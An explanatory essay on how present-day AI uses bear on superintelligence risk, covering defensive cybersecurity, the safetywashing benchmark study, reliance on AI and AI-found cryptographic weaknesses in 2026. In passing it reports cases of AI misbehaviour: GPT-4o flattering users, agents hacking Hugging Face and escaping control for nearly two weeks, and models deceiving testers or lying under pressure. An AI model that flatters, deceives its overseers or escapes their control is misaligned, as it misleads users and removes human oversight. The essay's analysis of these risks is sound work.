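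Automated safety research is the most promising of these applications and the hardest to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect it to help if it comes early enough relative to automated capabilities research. But an agent that can design, run and interpret a safety experiment can do much the same for a capabilities experiment. Whether the safety work comes first depends on what the agent's owner asks it to do and how many chips each project gets.

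### Finding flaws, outbreaks and falsehoods

The best evidence for defensive AI comes from software security. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a competition in which AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Attackers can search for flaws too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories expected AI models to get better at both attack and defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some signatories sell security products, but they had little reason to exaggerate how useful their own models would be to criminals.

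Whether a flaw-finding tool helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how fast defenders fix flaws. A software company that checks its own code before release can fix a flaw before any attacker sees it. A hospital with an old scanner that the manufacturer no longer updates may be unable to fix even a known flaw. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed in this way. A grant to replace old hospital equipment might therefore improve security more than a better flaw-finding tool would.

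Outbreak detection has a similar weakness. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, slightly before human experts sent a more detailed alert. But it rated them only three out of five for seriousness, and its researchers took days to realise how important the alert was.

AI can also correct false beliefs. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But someone else could use the same persuasive skill to spread the conspiracy theory.

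### Failing while the stakes are low

Widespread use exposes faults that developers' tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem, but users noticed within days and the company withdrew the update. It was much better to discover this flaw in a chatbot than in a system advising a government during a war.

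An early failure helps only if somebody notices it and fixes the cause. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, as the Inquirer reports. The company and its critics learned a lot about monitoring from the incident, which did much less damage than a catastrophe would have. A more capable system might have used the same delay to do something irreversible. Some failures may not appear in weak systems at all. For example, testing a model that is too clumsy to deceive its testers reveals little about a successor that can deceive them.

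There is also a moral objection to treating the public as testers. The people who discover a fault in a chatbot may be teenagers in distress who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A developer that learns from their experience may still owe them compensation.

Present-day AI can also lead people to build institutions that will matter more later. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and a tendency to make things up, hoping to find problems their own tests had missed. Staff at both companies gained practice in giving outsiders access and receiving bad news from them, although this was not independent oversight, since both companies benefit if customers think that AI is safe.

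Aviation shows how valuable the practice of reporting mistakes can become. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers report mistakes that didn't end in a crash. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported promptly. A similar system for AI would take years to earn people's trust, so it would be better to start with hospital assistants and coding agents than to wait for superintelligence.

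### What the revenue pays for

Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for an assistant that writes up doctors' notes. The vendor spends $500,000 of this on access to a frontier model, and the model's developer spends $300,000 answering the queries. That leaves the developer $200,000 to spend on its next model. Ten thousand such customers would provide $2 billion a year, even if none of them wanted to bring superintelligence closer.

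Growth in sales also attracts investors, who may provide far more money than customers do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. OpenAI had just said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities. Such caution reduces sales, so it is harder to sustain when investors want growth.

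However, this doesn't make every customer responsible for a frontier model. If investors would have funded the model anyway, one hospital's subscription affects only its own doctors' workload. Revenue can also pay for safety research. The effect on risk depends on how the developer spends the extra money, and a hospital could ask about that before signing a contract.

### When better means more capable

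Customers want AI that is accurate and follows instructions, and developers often provide this by making the whole model more capable, which also makes it better at dangerous tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a version of this problem in the tests researchers use to measure safety.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used a standard statistical method to combine each model's scores into a single "capabilities score", which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest, and −100% means that they are exactly reversed.

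| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
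| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such an improvement as safety progress. The more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

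These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they come from comparing tests, not applications. A quality can also be valuable despite a strong correlation, since patients benefit from an assistant that avoids misconceptions however the developer achieved it. But the result undermines the hope that making AI more useful will automatically make it safer.

Ren and colleagues recommended tests that a model can't pass just by being more capable. In 2025 Ren and several of the same researchers produced one called MASK, which asks a model a question neutrally, then gives it a reason to lie and compares the answers. Larger models were more accurate about facts but no more honest. A hospital choosing an AI assistant could use this kind of test, and so could someone worried about a superintelligence that deceives its makers.

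### Reliance

The more people depend on a system, the harder it is to withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users had lost only a favourite chatbot, and they had a better model available. A regulator who wanted to switch off the software behind a country's clinics, banks and power stations would face much stronger resistance.

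People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. Researchers in Poland reported in 2025 that doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall, but it is large enough to worry about. Clinics could guard against this loss of skill by having doctors work without AI on some days, which would also show whether the clinic could still function without it.

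### Can present harms add up to an existential risk?

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that today's AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if AGI never arrives. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could drive countries to develop weapons that would.

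Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways AI could raise long-term risk. Fear of falling behind in AI could make rival governments less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety. Technology companies could become too powerful for governments to regulate. In 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a proposed law requiring it to pay for news. Surveillance gives states more power over their own citizens, and a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under their definition.

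An example with invented numbers shows how a modest harm could affect long-term risk. Suppose the world has a 5% chance of a severe crisis each year, and 1% of such crises lead to a collapse from which it never recovers. The risk of such a collapse over 20 years is about 1%. If false information makes governments respond so badly that 2% of crises lead to such a collapse, the 20-year risk doubles to about 2%, even if the false information never directly kills anyone.

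The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic instability, weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have managed causes it to collapse. On this view, a lawyer fighting biased surveillance software may be reducing existential risk without thinking about superintelligence.

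The weak point is the claim that the harms keep accumulating. People respond to harm by suing, voting and passing laws, and societies have recovered from much worse than disinformation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their view as a hypothesis, and they deliberately don't weigh these dangers against AI's benefits. The argument is a good reason to study how present harms interact, but it doesn't show that every harm is a step towards extinction, and some harms, such as biased credit scores, are wrong even if they never threaten civilisation.

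### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a software update or payment is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The weaknesses are in that mathematics, so they had been there all along.

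The companies told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Mathematicians designed these methods to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the US standards for them don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

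Outsiders still know very little about the discovery. Nobody has said which methods it affects, or whether it breaks them or only weakens them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Britain's NCSC learned of it through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

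A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains why people should hurry even without an immediate threat. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to safer methods, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old ones. The data is in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

A clinic that needs to protect patients' records for 20 years and takes four years to switch encryption is safe only if a working attack is at least 24 years away, because spies can store messages now and read them later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Switching sooner protects future messages but not those that spies have already copied.

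An AI that finds a weakness can change both *y* and *z*. If only defenders know about the weakness, they have a reason to switch sooner, so *y* falls. If attackers learn about it, or have an AI that can find it too, *z* also falls. The two American companies worked separately, so if they found the same weakness, another laboratory with similar models could probably find it too. Keeping the method secret gives defenders more time to switch, but they still need to do it.

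The companies have therefore restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They are more open about less dangerous results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that the company judged did not affect any system in use. Publishing let other experts examine the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, while a subtle improvement may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. For the December findings, the public has to rely on the companies and intelligence agencies.

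Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the separate discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic support her point. Her argument supports defensive testing more than it supports building ever more capable models, since those models make rediscovery likely.

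The timing was lucky. The US government had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already used post-quantum protection. Green had written in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). If AI had found the weaknesses before a replacement existed, the warning would have been much less useful.

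The new methods may also need replacing one day. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on some of them. Goldwasser says that carrying it out would take quantum computing on an astronomical scale, so it threatens nobody now. Still, NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to prepare for cryptography to change faster than they are used to. An organisation is less vulnerable to the next discovery if it can replace one method without rebuilding everything around it. Hospitals and banks could likewise design their systems so that they can replace an AI model without rebuilding the rest.

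The discoveries can both lower and raise superintelligence risk. Better cryptography would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model, or for an escaped agent to break into other computers with forged credentials. But at least two companies now have models that can find weaknesses in the mathematics protecting the internet, and one of them lost control of its agents for nearly two weeks in July. The discoveries will reduce the danger only if people replace the weak methods before someone less careful finds the same flaws.

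### Four questions for a project

A funder, company or government can ask four questions about any proposed application:

- Whom does it protect, and could it harm others just as easily?
- Does it need frontier capability?
- Would it happen anyway?
- What does its revenue fund?

An AI that reads mammograms protects women whose cancer a radiologist might have missed, and it would be of little use to an attacker. It doesn't need a frontier model. Rich countries would probably get it without donor funding because it saves radiologists so much work, but a donor could make a difference in a country with few radiologists. Most of the revenue goes to a medical-imaging company, which is unlikely to spend it on superintelligence. The main long-term danger is that clinics will stop training enough people to read scans without the AI. Otherwise it has almost no effect on superintelligence risk, and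 its benefit to patients is reason enough to build it.

A general coding agent does badly when judged on the same questions. It can protect people by repairing software, but it can also attack software and speed up AI research. The best agents run on frontier models, and their sales help pay for the next models. Several companies are competing to build these agents and would do so without a subsidy, so a donor who subsidised one would add little except slightly more money for that competition.

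The answers change if a charity uses a coding agent only to find and repair flaws in the free software that hospitals and water companies depend on. Volunteers maintain much of this software and can't afford expert reviews, so the work might not happen otherwise. The charity would still pay a frontier developer a small amount, though it might avoid even that. It could first run an older open model on the same code and see how many flaws the model misses.
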